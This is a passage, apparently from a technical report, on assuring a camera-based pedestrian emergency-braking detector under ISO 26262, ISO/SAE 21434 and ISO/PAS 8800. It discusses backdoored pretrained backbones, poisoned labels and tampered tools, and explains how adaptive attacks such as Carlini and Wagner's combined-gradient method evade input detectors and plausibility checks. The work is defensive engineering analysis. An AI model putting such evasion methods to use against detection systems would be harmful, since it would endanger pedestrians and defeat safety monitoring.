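ISO/SAE 21434 calls for a customer to assess a supplier's cybersecurity engineering capability, then agree with the supplier on who does what in a *cybersecurity interface agreement*. In the braking example, this agreement is the natural place to require signed models, provenance records and a bill of materials that includes the backbone from the camera supplier.

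A labelling company fits the arrangement less well. It delivers no part of the vehicle and may employ nobody who knows the standard. The camera supplier could nevertheless agree similar duties with it, for example to:

- return each image with its original hash;
- record which annotator drew which box;
- report security incidents and staff misconduct;
- ask permission before passing work to a subcontractor.

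A public backbone comes with no contract. It resembles what the standard calls an off-the-shelf component, meaning one not made for a particular customer, such as an open-source software library. The team that integrates it has to collect the available cybersecurity documentation and judge whether the component suits the intended use and can meet its requirements. If the documentation is insufficient, the team has to carry out the missing cybersecurity activities itself.

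Engineers know how to assess a software library. They read the code, scan it for known weaknesses and test the interfaces. They would learn nothing from reading a pretrained backbone's millions of weights, and scanning for backdoors is unreliable. If the publisher does not disclose the training data, training a new backbone may be the only way to fill the gap in evidence completely.

### Data and tools under ISO/PAS 8800

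Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers data. Its dataset life cycle includes safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance, and integrity controls fit into it fairly easily. The safety analysis can cover who is able to alter the data and how the detector would then behave. The requirements can include a second annotator for every image with a pedestrian in the vehicle's path, verification can include comparing hashes, and versioning is part of maintenance.

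The scope of a dataset analysis depends on who takes part. ISO/PAS 8800 extends standards for malfunctions and functional insufficiencies, so a safety team could complete the analysis by considering only accidental errors, such as too few images of children or inconsistent bounding boxes. A security engineer would also consider the possibility that an annotator leaves out boxes on purpose.

Clause 15 covers confidence in AI development frameworks and the tools that support the AI safety life cycle. The idea comes from ISO 26262, which rates a software tool on whether a malfunction could introduce an error into the product or hide one, and on how likely the developers are to notice. If they are very likely to notice, the tool needs no further qualification.

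This reasoning fails for the tampered conversion tool. The supplier runs the complete test set on the 8-bit network after every conversion, which would reveal accidental faults in the tool. The tampered tool passes the same tests because no test image contains the trigger, so it could receive the most favourable rating. ISO 26262 also accepts long experience with a tool in earlier projects as a reason for confidence, but that experience is equally weak evidence if somebody has since replaced the tool.

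ISO/SAE 21434 covers part of this gap because it requires organisations to manage tools that can affect cybersecurity. For the conversion tool, the supplier could accept only signed releases, run them on a separate computer and record the version used for each detector. It could also convert the network with two independently developed tools and compare the rounded weights. This comparison works only if both tools use the same rounding method, since different methods can produce different weights even when neither tool has been tampered with.

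### A pretrained model of unknown origin

Suppose the camera supplier discovers shortly before sign-off that an engineer took the detector's backbone from a public website, and that nobody can determine who trained it or on what data. The detector has met its accuracy targets and passed every test. The supplier must now decide what it can still claim in the safety argument.

The test results remain valid for ordinary traffic, but the claim that no simple roadside object can switch the detector off is weaker. The supplier can't use the origin of the weights as evidence for this claim, and the scanning results above are too poor to replace that evidence. Fine-tuning on the supplier's own clean data doesn't establish the claim either, because Jin and colleagues' attack relies on such fine-tuning.

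The cleanest solution is to replace the backbone with one whose data and training the supplier can document. This takes time, may reduce accuracy, and requires the supplier to repeat the tests. It does not prove that the new backbone is free of backdoors, but the supplier can name the people and systems that had access and explain how it controlled them.

If replacement is impossible, the manufacturer can keep the detector but not rely on it in the safety argument. ISO 26262 allows a team to split an ASIL D requirement between two independent elements, assigning ASIL D to one and QM to the other. The detector would become the QM element, and a second channel, such as one based on radar and LiDAR, would have to meet the whole requirement for detecting pedestrians.

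The second channel must not use the same backbone as the first. If the manufacturer runs a standard detector and an adversarially trained one, and both were built from the same downloaded model, one backdoor trigger could disable both. A bill of materials that records each network's backbone would show the shared origin, but comparing their ordinary error rates might not.

Even a detector that is given no safety credit can cause harm if it can trigger the brakes. An attacker may have planted a backdoor that makes the detector report a pedestrian where there is none, and the vehicle would then stop on a fast road. The manufacturer could require the second channel to confirm a detection before full braking, but the vehicle would then lose most of the benefit of the camera.

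## Input detectors as safety mechanisms

The supplier can keep the pedestrian detector and add an *input detector*, a program that checks each camera image and raises an alarm if the image looks unusual or tampered with. After an alarm, the vehicle does not rely on the pedestrian detector for that image and slows down or stops. A single input detector could in principle catch snowstorms, adversarial panels and backdoor triggers. ISO 26262 calls this kind of function a safety mechanism, and the manufacturer would like to count it in the safety argument.

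### How a safety mechanism earns credit

Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of the chip maker's safety documentation, defines a safety mechanism as a technical solution that detects faults or controls failures in order to reach or maintain a safe state. *Diagnostic coverage* measures the mechanism's effectiveness as the proportion of a hardware element's failure rate that it detects or controls. Engineers state failure rates in FIT, where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation.

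Suppose a memory chip in the camera computer fails dangerously at 100 FIT. A mechanism with 60% coverage leaves 40 FIT undetected, one with 90% leaves 10 FIT, and one with 99% leaves 1 FIT. The ASIL D target for everything that can violate the safety goal is 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 10 FIT, so with 90% coverage this chip alone would use up the whole target.

Part 5 of ISO 26262 has an annex on evaluating coverage, which was marked as informative in the first edition (ISO, 2011). The annex rates mechanisms for common hardware failures in three bands, which *汽车电子功能安全标准ISO26262解析(七)*, a Chinese blog post, gives as 60% (low), 90% (medium) and 99% (high).

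A mechanism also has to react in time. The *fault tolerant time interval* is the time from a fault to the hazardous event if nothing intervenes. Suppose a panel begins to hide the pedestrian when the vehicle is 30 m away. On the braking assumptions used earlier, a vehicle at 50 km/h needs about 21 m to stop, which leaves about 9 m, or 0.65 seconds, to detect the problem and start braking, or six frames at ten frames per second.

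When an input detector rejects an input, the system needs a safe state to switch to. SMIRK, an open-source research prototype for pedestrian emergency braking, was designed to ask the driver to take over when its detector rejects an image, according to *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021). A level 4 vehicle has no driver to ask, so it has to slow down, stop or continue on its other sensors.

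Finally, the mechanism should not fail for the same reason as the component it monitors. ISO distinguishes common cause failures, in which one event disables several elements, from cascading failures, in which one element's failure causes another to fail. An input detector that reads the pedestrian detector's internal features can fail in both ways. A corrupted weights file would distort both the pedestrian detector's output and the features the input detector checks.

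An input detector can also stop working without anyone noticing, which engineers call a *latent fault*. The vehicle can guard against this by feeding the detector a known abnormal image at every start and checking that it raises an alarm.

### Why a true-positive rate is not diagnostic coverage

Researchers usually report an input detector's *true-positive rate*, the share of abnormal test images that it flags. A 90% true-positive rate does not by itself justify a supplier's claim of medium coverage, because coverage and true-positive rate measure different things.

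Diagnostic coverage is a share of a failure rate, which describes hardware. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, from the manual of a safety analysis tool, defines failure rate as the probability density of failure divided by the probability of survival, which is roughly the chance that a part still working now fails in the next hour. A trained network does not wear out. Engineers from the chip maker Infineon and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS point out that ISO 26262 sets no failure-rate targets for software and prescribes development and verification methods instead (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control*).

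Without failure rates, an input detector's measured detection rate depends on which images the tester collects. Suppose a detector flags 98% of images with dense fog and 10% of images with adversarial panels. On a test set of 900 foggy images and 100 with panels, it flags 892 of 1,000, or 89.2%. On a set with 500 of each, it flags 54%. A hardware engineer can weight each type of failure by how often it occurs in the field. Nobody knows how often each type of abnormal image occurs, and an attacker can change those frequencies.

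An input detector's true-positive rate measures the share of abnormal images it flags, not the share of missed pedestrians it catches. Suppose the pedestrian detector misses 100 people on a test drive, each in a different image, and 30 of those images are abnormal. An input detector that flags 90% of abnormal images catches 27 of those 30 misses. If it flags none of the other 70 images, it covers 27% of the dangerous errors.

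Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain how errors and abnormal inputs come apart. They use a traffic-sign recogniser for European roads:

- A Chinese sign lies outside the conditions for which the vehicle was designed.
- A rare European sign lies inside those conditions, but the training data contained too few examples of it.
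- A common European sign can lie inside the conditions and the data, and the network may still have failed to learn it.

A detector that compares images with the training data will probably flag the Chinese sign and may flag the rare one, but is unlikely to flag the common one. It can also flag many unfamiliar scenes that the vehicle would handle safely. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "out of distribution" as a synonym for "unsafe". They add that being correct 99% of the time does not guarantee safety, since the remaining 1% can cause serious hazards.

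The supplier could instead measure the share of missed pedestrians for which the input detector raises an alarm in time. This measure is much closer to coverage, although it is still an average over the supplier's test drives.

The usual notion of diagnostic coverage still applies to the computer that runs the network. Error-correcting memory may well detect 99% of the relevant memory faults, but it will not detect an adversarial panel at the crossing, because the panel does not cause memory faults.

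### How input detectors work

Most input detectors calculate a score for each image and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. They differ in how they calculate it.

*Confidence scores* use the network's own output. A classifier produces a number *z*, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The simplest input detector raises an alarm when the highest probability is low. One weakness is that softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. With two classes, logits of 12 and 2 give the first class a probability of 99.995%, as do logits of 4 and −6.

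*Energy scores* keep the information that softmax discards. The energy, −log Σ exp(*z*) summed over all classes, is about −12 in the first case and −4 in the second. If the training images usually produce an energy near −12, the second image is suspicious even though the network appears just as certain. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of several such scores in which none was best on every dataset and model, but the plain softmax probability did best overall.

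Other methods estimate uncertainty by comparing the outputs of several networks or of several randomised runs of one network. Hodge and colleagues consider these approximate methods insufficient for most safety-critical uses during operation and suitable only for verification and for systems with a low SIL.

*Feature distance* compares the numbers inside the network with those that the training images produced. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance

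*D* = √((*o* − *μ*) *S*⁻¹ (*o* − *μ*)ᵀ),

where *o* is the vector for the new image, *μ* the average vector for its class and *S* the covariance matrix, which describes how much the values vary and how they vary together. Suppose one feature averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, another averages 20 with a standard deviation of 10, and the two are uncorrelated. An image with the values 7 and 20 has a distance of 4. An image with the values 5 and 30 has a distance of only 1, although its raw difference from the average is five times as large.

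*Reconstruction* uses a second network, an autoencoder, which learns to compress and rebuild training images. It usually rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between an image and its copy triggers the alarm. Because the autoencoder does not use the pedestrian detector's weights, it is more independent of the detector than a confidence score is, unless both networks use the same downloaded backbone or the same poisoned training images.

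*Plausibility checks* test whether outputs make sense together. A pedestrian who was 20 m ahead in the last frame cannot have vanished in a tenth of a second, and a solid object in the radar data should also appear in the camera image. ISO 26262 lists plausibility checks and external monitoring among its methods for detecting software errors (*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, 2018). These checks don't need a learned model of what is normal, but someone has to write the rules.

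An adversarial panel is hard to detect with methods that use the whole image. At 30 m, the panel in the earlier calculation filled 0.15% of the image, and the rest was an ordinary street. Detection is weaker for abnormal inputs that resemble normal ones, which Hodge and colleagues describe as an open problem.

### Results on driving data

In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024), Henriksson, Berger and colleagues tested three networks that assign every pixel of a street image to a class such as road, car or person. They used networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of images from German cities, and tested them on images from Germany, the United States and Israel. They computed the Mahalanobis distance for each pixel and rejected the pixels whose distance exceeded a threshold.

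In this evaluation, *risk* is 1 minus the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class, and *coverage* is the share of pixels that still receive a prediction. This coverage is unrelated to diagnostic coverage, and a stricter threshold lowers it. Rejecting pixels lowered coverage but greatly reduced risk, even on datasets that the networks had not seen.

As an example of a safety requirement, Henriksson and colleagues set a maximum risk of 15% and a minimum coverage of 50%. The three networks' average overlap on the Cityscapes validation images was 80.1% to 82.5%, which corresponds to a risk of 17.5% to 19.9%. All three would therefore exceed the risk limit in familiar surroundings unless the input detector rejected some pixels.

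For a vehicle, the coverage limit is the more worrying figure. At 50% coverage, the input detector may reject half the image, easily enough to contain a pedestrian 25 m away. If the vehicle ignores rejected areas, it may hit the pedestrian, but if it treats them as obstacles, it will very often brake unnecessarily. The requirement applies only to the network, and Henriksson and colleagues expect stricter requirements for the full perception system.

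*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) reports simulator tests of SMIRK's whole braking function. The input detector rejected every basic geometric shape on a collision course, so the vehicle never braked for one. SMIRK started emergency braking in all the pedestrian scenarios, but braking barely reduced the speed in one where a person ran towards the car from 20 m away while the car was travelling at 16 m/s.

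The SMIRK result is the closest to the braking example, and it supports a claim about unusual objects that nobody designed to deceive the system. It is weak evidence about adversarial panels, because its plain geometric shapes are easy to tell from a person and nobody optimised them against the input detector.

Both studies predate the newest perception networks. Hodge and colleagues warn that results depend heavily on the choice of abnormal samples, so a result from one benchmark does not apply to another, or to the streets where the vehicle will drive.

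### A motor-control case from 2025

Infineon and Fraunhofer IKS tested input detectors on a much simpler task. An electric motor's controller needs the rotor's position, which a physical sensor normally measures. Scholz and colleagues replaced the sensor with a small neural network that estimates the position from currents and voltages. They require the estimate to stay within 3° of the true position in at least 95% of cases when the input signals change in plausible ways.

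They altered the signals in several ways and found that the network tolerated some changes but not others. An input detector should raise an alarm for the changes the network does not tolerate, but not for the others. The team compared four methods. Two use the Mahalanobis distance or the diagonal distance, a variant that needs less computation and is based on the known relation between voltage and current. The other two estimate how common a signal is in the training data, with a smoothed density (KDE) or with histograms (HBOS). The table shows the approximate share of samples that each method flagged at the strongest change.

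| Change to the signals | Should the method flag it? | Mahalanobis | Diagonal | KDE | HBOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification error (gain) | No | 60% | 18% | 78% | 83% |
| Constant offset (bias) | Yes | 20% | 5% | 50% | 65% |
| Random noise | Yes | 90% | 42% | 95% | 100% |
| Time shift | Yes | 78% | 5% | 75% | 65% |
| Missing, frozen or briefly disturbed values | No | 3% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

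HBOS caught the most offset errors and all the noise, but it flagged 83% of samples with an amplification error that the network handled well. The diagonal distance raised the fewest unnecessary alarms but missed 95% of the offset errors. Offset errors matter most because they can push the network's error beyond the limit even at sizes that a normal current sensor may produce.

The results are probably somewhat optimistic because the team tuned the threshold separately for each method and type of change. A controller in service has to use one threshold for all changes, since the next one cannot be predicted. The last row is also weak evidence, because the changes affected only about 1% of the data. Even a method that caught every altered sample would have flagged only about one more sample in a hundred.

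Scholz and colleagues conclude that no single method detects every type of change and that OOD detection alone may not be enough. They recommend combining it with system-level checks. The network's inputs in this study are a few electrical signals with known physical relations, so the same methods are unlikely to work much better on images with millions of colour values.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

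Researchers often report an input detector's true-positive rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%, meaning the detector flags one normal image in twenty. At ten frames per second, a vehicle processes 36,000 images per hour, and the detector flags 1,800 of them by mistake. To flag only one by mistake per hour, it would need a false-alarm rate of 1/36,000, or about 0.003%.

The supplier can reduce false alarms by requiring several flagged frames in a row. False alarms in successive frames are not independent, however, because a strange shop front stays in view for several seconds. If they were, three in a row would occur about four times per hour and five in a row about once in 94 hours. Suppose instead that a falsely flagged frame is followed by another in 90% of cases. The 1,800 flagged frames then form 180 streaks averaging ten frames, and most of these streaks are long enough to meet either requirement.

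| Flagged frames needed in a row | False alarms per hour, frames independent | False alarms per hour, frames in streaks | Distance driven between first and last frame at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,710 | 180 | 0 m |
| 3 | 4.3 | 146 | 2.8 m |
| 5 | 0.01 | 118 | 5.6 m |
| 51 | practically none | 0.9 | 69 m |

When false alarms come in streaks, the filter needs 51 frames, or five seconds, to reach about one false alarm per hour, but the vehicle must brake within six frames of the panel taking effect. Filtering over time therefore helps with flickering errors but cannot remove false alarms caused by the scene itself. The supplier has to measure how long false alarms last on real drives, because the 5% figure does not include their duration.

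Even one false alarm per hour would be a burden. If the input detector prevents one dangerous error in 1,000 hours, it raises 1,000 false alarms for each useful one. The vehicle cannot brake hard at every alarm, because a car behind might hit it. A mild response, such as the slowdown to 30 km/h suggested earlier for the robust channel, is more practical. ISO 26262 lists this kind of response, graceful degradation, among its methods for handling software errors.

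### Attackers who know the input detector

The tests so far used inputs that nobody had designed to pass the input detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, were early to examine what happens when somebody does. They took ten input detectors from seven papers and attacked each of them under three threat models:

- The attacker does not know that an input detector exists.
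- The attacker knows the method and all its parameters.
- The attacker knows the method but has to train a copy on separate data.

Six of the ten detectors were significantly less effective than their developers believed, even against attackers who did not know about them. Against attacks tailored to each detector, five provided no additional robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

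One of the ten was a second network trained to separate normal images from adversarial ones. On handwritten digits, it was 98% accurate at detecting adversarial images that had not been in its training data. Carlini and Wagner then combined the two networks into a single function. Let *Z*F be the classifier's logits and *Z*D the input detector's output, which is positive when it suspects an attack. They added an extra class, "adversarial", with the logit

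(*Z*D + 1) · max *Z*F.

If *Z*D is positive, this value exceeds every ordinary logit and the combined function outputs "adversarial". If *Z*D is negative, it outputs the usual class. The attacker can run an ordinary gradient search on the combined function for an image that lands in a chosen wrong class. Any image that does so also evades the input detector. The search succeeded every time, and the images needed only about 10% more distortion than without the input detector.

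On small colour photographs, a similar method had a 40% false-alarm rate when set to detect 70% of the attacks, even when the attacker was unaware of the method. At ten frames per second, that would be 14,400 false alarms per hour.

### Detection is nearly as hard as correct classification

These results left open whether a better input detector could succeed. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting that something is wrong with an image is only slightly easier than classifying it correctly.

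Consider a classifier that may also reject an image. It is robust at distance *ε* for an image *x* if it classifies *x* correctly and, for every image within *ε* of *x*, either gives the correct class or rejects it. Tramèr shows how to turn it into a classifier that never needs to reject and is robust at distance *ε*/2:

1. Take an image *x*′ that an attacker has moved by at most *ε*/2 from *x*. If the original classifier accepts *x*′, use its answer.
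2. If it rejects *x*′, search all images within *ε*/2 of *x*′ for one that it accepts, and use the answer for that image.

The search always finds an image that the classifier accepts, because *x* itself is accepted and is within *ε*/2 of *x*′. Any image it finds is at most *ε*/2 + *ε*/2 = *ε* away from *x*, so the classifier's answer for that image must be correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

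The new classifier is far too slow to use because the search in step 2 is intractable for a neural network. Tramèr argues that it would still be surprising for this classifier to beat the best known ones, since the evidence at the time suggested that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computation does. The theorem can therefore be used to check whether published claims are plausible.

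Tramèr applied his reduction between detection and classification to 14 input detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known. For example, one detector's developers claimed 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 2.9 in the L2 norm. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best result was 30%. Most of the developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, not against attacks adapted to the detector.

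A safety assessor can use the same test with newer figures. The best CIFAR-10 classifier on the RobustBench leaderboard in April 2026 had a robust accuracy of 73.71% for changes of up to 8/255. If a supplier claims that its input detector achieves 90% on the same images at 16/255, the assessor should ask for the adaptive attacks before accepting the claim.

The theorem does not cover the panel at the crossing because it requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality (a direct route is never longer than a detour), and patch size does not obey it. An attacker could change a small square in one corner of an image, then another in the opposite corner. Each change is a small patch, but a single patch covering both would fill the whole image. Tramèr's result therefore neither rules out a good patch detector nor supports one.

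### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

For patches, the evidence comes from experiments such as the 2025 study by Zheng and colleagues, described earlier, in which adaptive attacks could substantially bypass the defences. The study covered patch defences in general, not only input detectors.

Seven monitors almost entirely missed ud din and Ahmed's 2026 attack on the vehicle's internal network, which shows a limit of plausibility checks over time. An attacker can get around a rule that pedestrians cannot vanish between two frames by moving a pedestrian's estimated position sideways a few centimetres per frame until the pedestrian appears to be on the pavement.

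A plausibility check can still make an attack harder, since the attacker has to pass the check as well as fool the network. The supplier can estimate how much harder by testing attacks designed to do both. Without such a test, the supplier has no basis for lowering the attack feasibility rating.

### Triggering the alarm on purpose

An attacker can also make the input detector raise a false alarm. This is usually much easier than avoiding an alarm, because almost any sufficiently strange pattern will do and the attacker doesn't need to calculate gradients or copy the network. In the braking example, somebody could hang a poster of random coloured noise at the crossing or shine a lamp at the camera. If the vehicles respond to an alarm by stopping, one poster can stop every vehicle in the fleet that passes it.

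The poster scores 0 points on the attack potential scale, as the published patch did, so the attack's feasibility is high. The impact depends on the vehicle's response. If it brakes hard in moving traffic, a following car may hit it and people may be hurt. If it slows gradually to 30 km/h, the damage is mostly lost time.

The input detector's false-alarm rate on test drives does not limit its false-alarm rate under attack. The test-drive rate, like the pedestrian detector's random miss rate, is an average over ordinary streets, and an attacker can raise the rate to nearly 100% at one place. Raising the detector's threshold makes this attack harder but makes it easier to hide an adversarial panel.

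An attacker can also force alarms to prepare another attack. If a fleet keeps stopping at the same crossing, the operator may raise the threshold or switch the input detector off there, and the attacker can then put up the panel that hides pedestrians without being noticed. An attacker who knows that an alarm makes the vehicle rely on radar can trigger the alarm and then interfere with the radar.

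The safe response should therefore be one the manufacturer can tolerate at any time and place, even if someone else chooses when it happens. Slowing down gradually meets this condition better than an emergency stop. Stopping in the lane of a fast road does not meet it, although it may be the right response to a genuine failure of all sensors. The TARA should list the alarm as an asset and a forced stop as a damage scenario.

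### Claims that an input detector can support

ISO/PAS 8800 has one subclause on technical safety measures during operation, which would cover an input detector, and another on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments (ISO). The manufacturer can therefore describe the detector's benefit in words and measured results instead of claiming a coverage band. The table applies this to the braking example.

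| Claim in the safety argument | Accidental inputs | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The input detector flags 95% of images with fog of a stated density | Supported, if the test images represent real fog | Not relevant |
| It raises an alarm in time for half of the pedestrians that the detector misses | Supported, if the test drives represent the operating conditions | Supported only for the attacks tried, and a stronger one may lower the share |
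| It has 90% diagnostic coverage | Not supported, because the errors have no known failure rate | Not supported, because the attacker chooses the errors |
| False alarms occur less than once per hour | Supported by about three hours of representative driving without one, at 95% confidence | Not supported, because an attacker can cause them at will |
| After an alarm, the vehicle slows to 30 km/h within a stated time | Supported by ordinary tests | Supported, unless the attacker can also reach the software that slows the vehicle |
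| Slowing to 30 km/h at any place is acceptably safe | Supported, if the hazard analysis covers it | Supported, if the analysis also assumes that somebody chooses the place |

The claims about how the vehicle responds to an alarm are the strongest, because they do not depend on what caused the alarm. The claims about recognising dangerous images are useful when the danger comes from fog, dirt or strange objects, but weak when it comes from an attacker who adapts to the detector.

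The input detector may still be worth installing for security reasons. It can catch an attacker who doesn't know about the detector and prints a published pattern, although Carlini and Wagner's results show that even this needs testing. It also records alarms, so if twenty vehicles report one at the same crossing on the same morning, the operator can send someone to look at the poster, whether it was meant to hide pedestrians or to stop the cars.

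## Conflicting requirements and the joint assurance case

A forced stop protects people, but an attacker can also exploit it. Measures against attackers can also make a vehicle less safe. BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2018), a code of practice known as PAS 11281, gives the example of an access system that stays locked when it fails, which keeps intruders out but prevents people inside from escaping a fire. The braking example contains several such conflicts, which the manufacturer has to resolve before it can argue that the vehicle is safe.

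### Message authentication and reaction time

The computer that runs the pedestrian detector sends its brake command over the vehicle's internal network. According to BSI, attacks on vehicles typically exploit the fact that any device on this network can send a safety-related message and the receiver will act on it. A security team will therefore want the brakes to check which device sent each command.

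A packet on a CAN bus, a widely used vehicle network, carries 8 bytes, while a modern digital signature takes about 64. A signed command would fill nine packets instead of one, so a bus that is 40% busy would need 360% of its capacity to sign everything. BSI considers it infeasible to sign every CAN packet, but accepts unauthenticated messages on a real-time bus only if the manufacturer can show that no outside source or untrusted device can reach that bus.

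Shorter codes made with a shared secret key are a compromise. A 4-byte code takes up half the packet, and a random guess passes about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Computing the codes still takes time, and Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI*, warn that strong cryptography can overload a small control unit and make it miss deadlines. They describe SEDAN, a framework that optimises key sizes and plans the message schedule at design time. In experiments with data from a Chevrolet Camaro, SEDAN met all safety-critical deadlines.

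Authenticating brake commands usually adds little delay. At 50 km/h, an extra 2 ms lengthens the stopping distance by about 3 cm. A failed authentication check is more dangerous. If a workshop installs a replacement control unit with the wrong key, the brakes will reject genuine commands, and the vehicle will not stop for a pedestrian. If the brakes accept commands that fail the check, an attacker can forge them. The vehicle could instead slow gradually after repeated failures, if the manufacturer can accept that an attacker could trigger this response.

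None of this protects against an adversarial panel. The detector's list omits the pedestrian, but the list is authentic.

### Quick fixes and revalidation

BSI recommends that manufacturers distribute an update at a speed that reflects the severity of the problem, but also that nobody update a safety-relevant system until they have assessed the effect on safety and security. For a learned component, that assessment can finish months after the severity of the problem requires an update.

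Suppose somebody publishes the design of a panel that hides pedestrians from the detector, and a copy appears at the crossing from the earlier calculation, where the fleet misses 100 pedestrians a day. The supplier retrains the network with such panels in the training data. Retraining changes the weights, so the supplier has to repeat the earlier test of 3 million ordinary encounters without a miss. With 100 test vehicles that each meet 200 pedestrians a day, this takes 150 days, during which the panel could hide 15,000 pedestrians.

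Releasing the new network untested looks better on these figures. Even if its ordinary miss rate were ten times higher, the fleet would miss about 100 pedestrians in a year. But the manufacturer can contain the attack without changing the weights, by having the panel removed, taking the crossing out of the vehicles' operating area, or limiting their speed there. Containment works well for a known location, but it becomes less effective if people hang copies all over the country, which strengthens the case for an early release.

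The supplier can also shorten the 150 days by replaying recorded drives through the new network. The recordings lose value with each use, because developers gradually tune the network to them. BSI recommends that a designated person approve any decision by the manufacturer to delay the update, with a documented justification and an assessment of the added risk.

### Logging and privacy

After a collision, investigators need to know whether the detector failed by chance or because of an attack. BSI recommends recording all significant actions with timestamps, in a form that an attacker cannot alter. It adds that the records may contain personal data and that the law may restrict how a manufacturer stores them.

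A list of the detector's outputs would raise few privacy concerns but would help little here, because a missed pedestrian would not appear in it. Investigators would want the camera images, which show faces, number plates and the places a passenger visited. The images could also help an attacker. BSI points out that information about traffic movements might identify a valuable target.

Recording everything is impractical, since uncompressed images of 1920 × 1080 pixels at ten frames per second amount to about 224 GB an hour. A vehicle could instead keep the last 30 seconds in memory and save them only after hard braking, a collision, an input detector alarm or a disagreement between camera and radar. This protects the privacy of most people on most journeys, but it loses the cases in which the camera missed a pedestrian, no other sensor disagreed and the person stepped back in time. The manufacturer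 would then learn about the cause only after a more serious incident.

Logging also competes with braking for computing time. BSI warns against logging that increases the risk of unsafe failure, but also notes that a vehicle that gives logging low priority may lose records if the power fails.

### Redundancy under attack

Engineers often use a *beta factor* to describe the weakness that remains after they add a second channel. It is the share of a channel's dangerous failures that affect both channels at once. If each channel fails in 1 in 10,000 encounters and the failures are independent, both fail in 1 in 100 million. With a beta factor of 1%, both fail in about 1 in a million, and almost all of those double failures have a shared cause.

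A beta factor estimated from ordinary failures does not account for attacks, because an attacker looks for whatever the channels share. If the camera and radar units use different physics, processors and suppliers, but both accept software updates signed with the same key, anyone who steals the key can disable both. A failure analysis would miss this weakness because the channels remain almost perfectly independent for random faults.

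Attacking each sensor separately is harder, but extra sensors give an attacker more targets. The table uses assumed attack success probabilities of 50% for the camera, 20% for the radar and 30% for the LiDAR. Its other assumptions are that the attacks are independent, that the attacker tries all of them, and that hiding a pedestrian is as easy as faking one.

| The vehicle brakes if a pedestrian appears to | Attacker hides a pedestrian | Attacker causes false braking |
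|---|---|---|
| the camera | 50% | 50% |
| the camera or the radar | 10% | 60% |
| both the camera and the radar | 60% | 10% |
| at least two of camera, radar and LiDAR | 25% | 25% |

Adding radar makes one attack much harder and the other easier. Voting among three sensors improves on the camera alone in both columns, but if all three units shared an update key, an attacker who stole it could still defeat the voting. BSI advises manufacturers to include the larger attack surface when calculating the benefit of redundancy, and warns that the remaining gain may be minimal. It also notes that an attack makes simultaneous failures credible, such as unintended acceleration while the brakes fail. A safety team that considers only random faults would normally dismiss this combination as too improbable.

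### Requirements that cannot all hold

Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues (2025), in *From Bouncing Break-ins to Frictional Firewalls*, study conflicting requirements in automotive braking systems. Starting from HARA and TARA, which teams often carry out separately, they find that some security features compromise a safety requirement and that some sets of requirements cannot be satisfied together. They classify these interactions with a small logical model of systems in which software controls machinery, and consider whether requirements still hold when the system changes.

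The importance of change is easy to see with three invented requirements:

1. The brakes carry out every genuine braking command within 100 ms.
2. The brakes carry out only commands with a valid authentication code.
3. A vehicle with a replaced control unit can drive on until the next workshop visit, when a mechanic installs the keys.

The first two requirements are compatible as long as every genuine command has a valid code. After the replacement, genuine commands have no valid code, so the vehicle must brake under the first requirement and must not brake under the second, and no design can satisfy all three. The safety and security teams could each approve their own requirement without noticing the conflict, because it comes from a maintenance rule and appears only after a repair. The simplest solution is to change the third requirement so that the vehicle cannot drive without its cryptographic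 keys.

Arnaboldi and colleagues suggest that understanding such interactions helps engineers revise a design even if they don't use formal methods. Their paper presents ideas and an example, so it does not show how common bad interactions are in real projects.

### Analysing faults and attacks together

The simplest joint analysis is a cross-check. In *SaSeVAL* (2021), security experts collect the damage scenarios from a first TARA that seem relevant to safety, then work with safety experts to compare them with the hazardous events in the finished HARA. The comparison finds events that appear in only one list. It is less likely to find an event that needs both a fault and an attack, since neither list would contain it.

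*SAHARA* extends HARA with security threats. *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (2017), a survey of seven joint methods, describes its steps. The team first carries out a HARA, then lists threats with STRIDE, a checklist of six types of attack such as spoofing and tampering. It rates each threat by the resources and know-how it requires and by its criticality, and these ratings determine a security level. The team includes threats with a criticality above 2, on a scale that ends at 3, in the safety analysis because they may violate a safety goal.

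This selection rule suits the braking example because it uses only criticality. The panel is referred to the safety team whatever its feasibility score, and the earlier scores ranged from very low to high. STRIDE suits the example less well because the panel corrupts nothing inside the vehicle.

*FMVEA* (failure mode, vulnerabilities and effects analysis) adds attacks to the worksheet that engineers use to list how each component can fail and what the effects are. For the detector, the worksheet would list fog, a memory fault, poisoned labels and an adversarial panel as separate causes of the same effect, "omits a pedestrian". This makes it clear that a planned safety mechanism, such as error-correcting memory, covers only one of the causes. Because the worksheet treats components one at a time, it is poor at finding combinations of failures or attacks across components.

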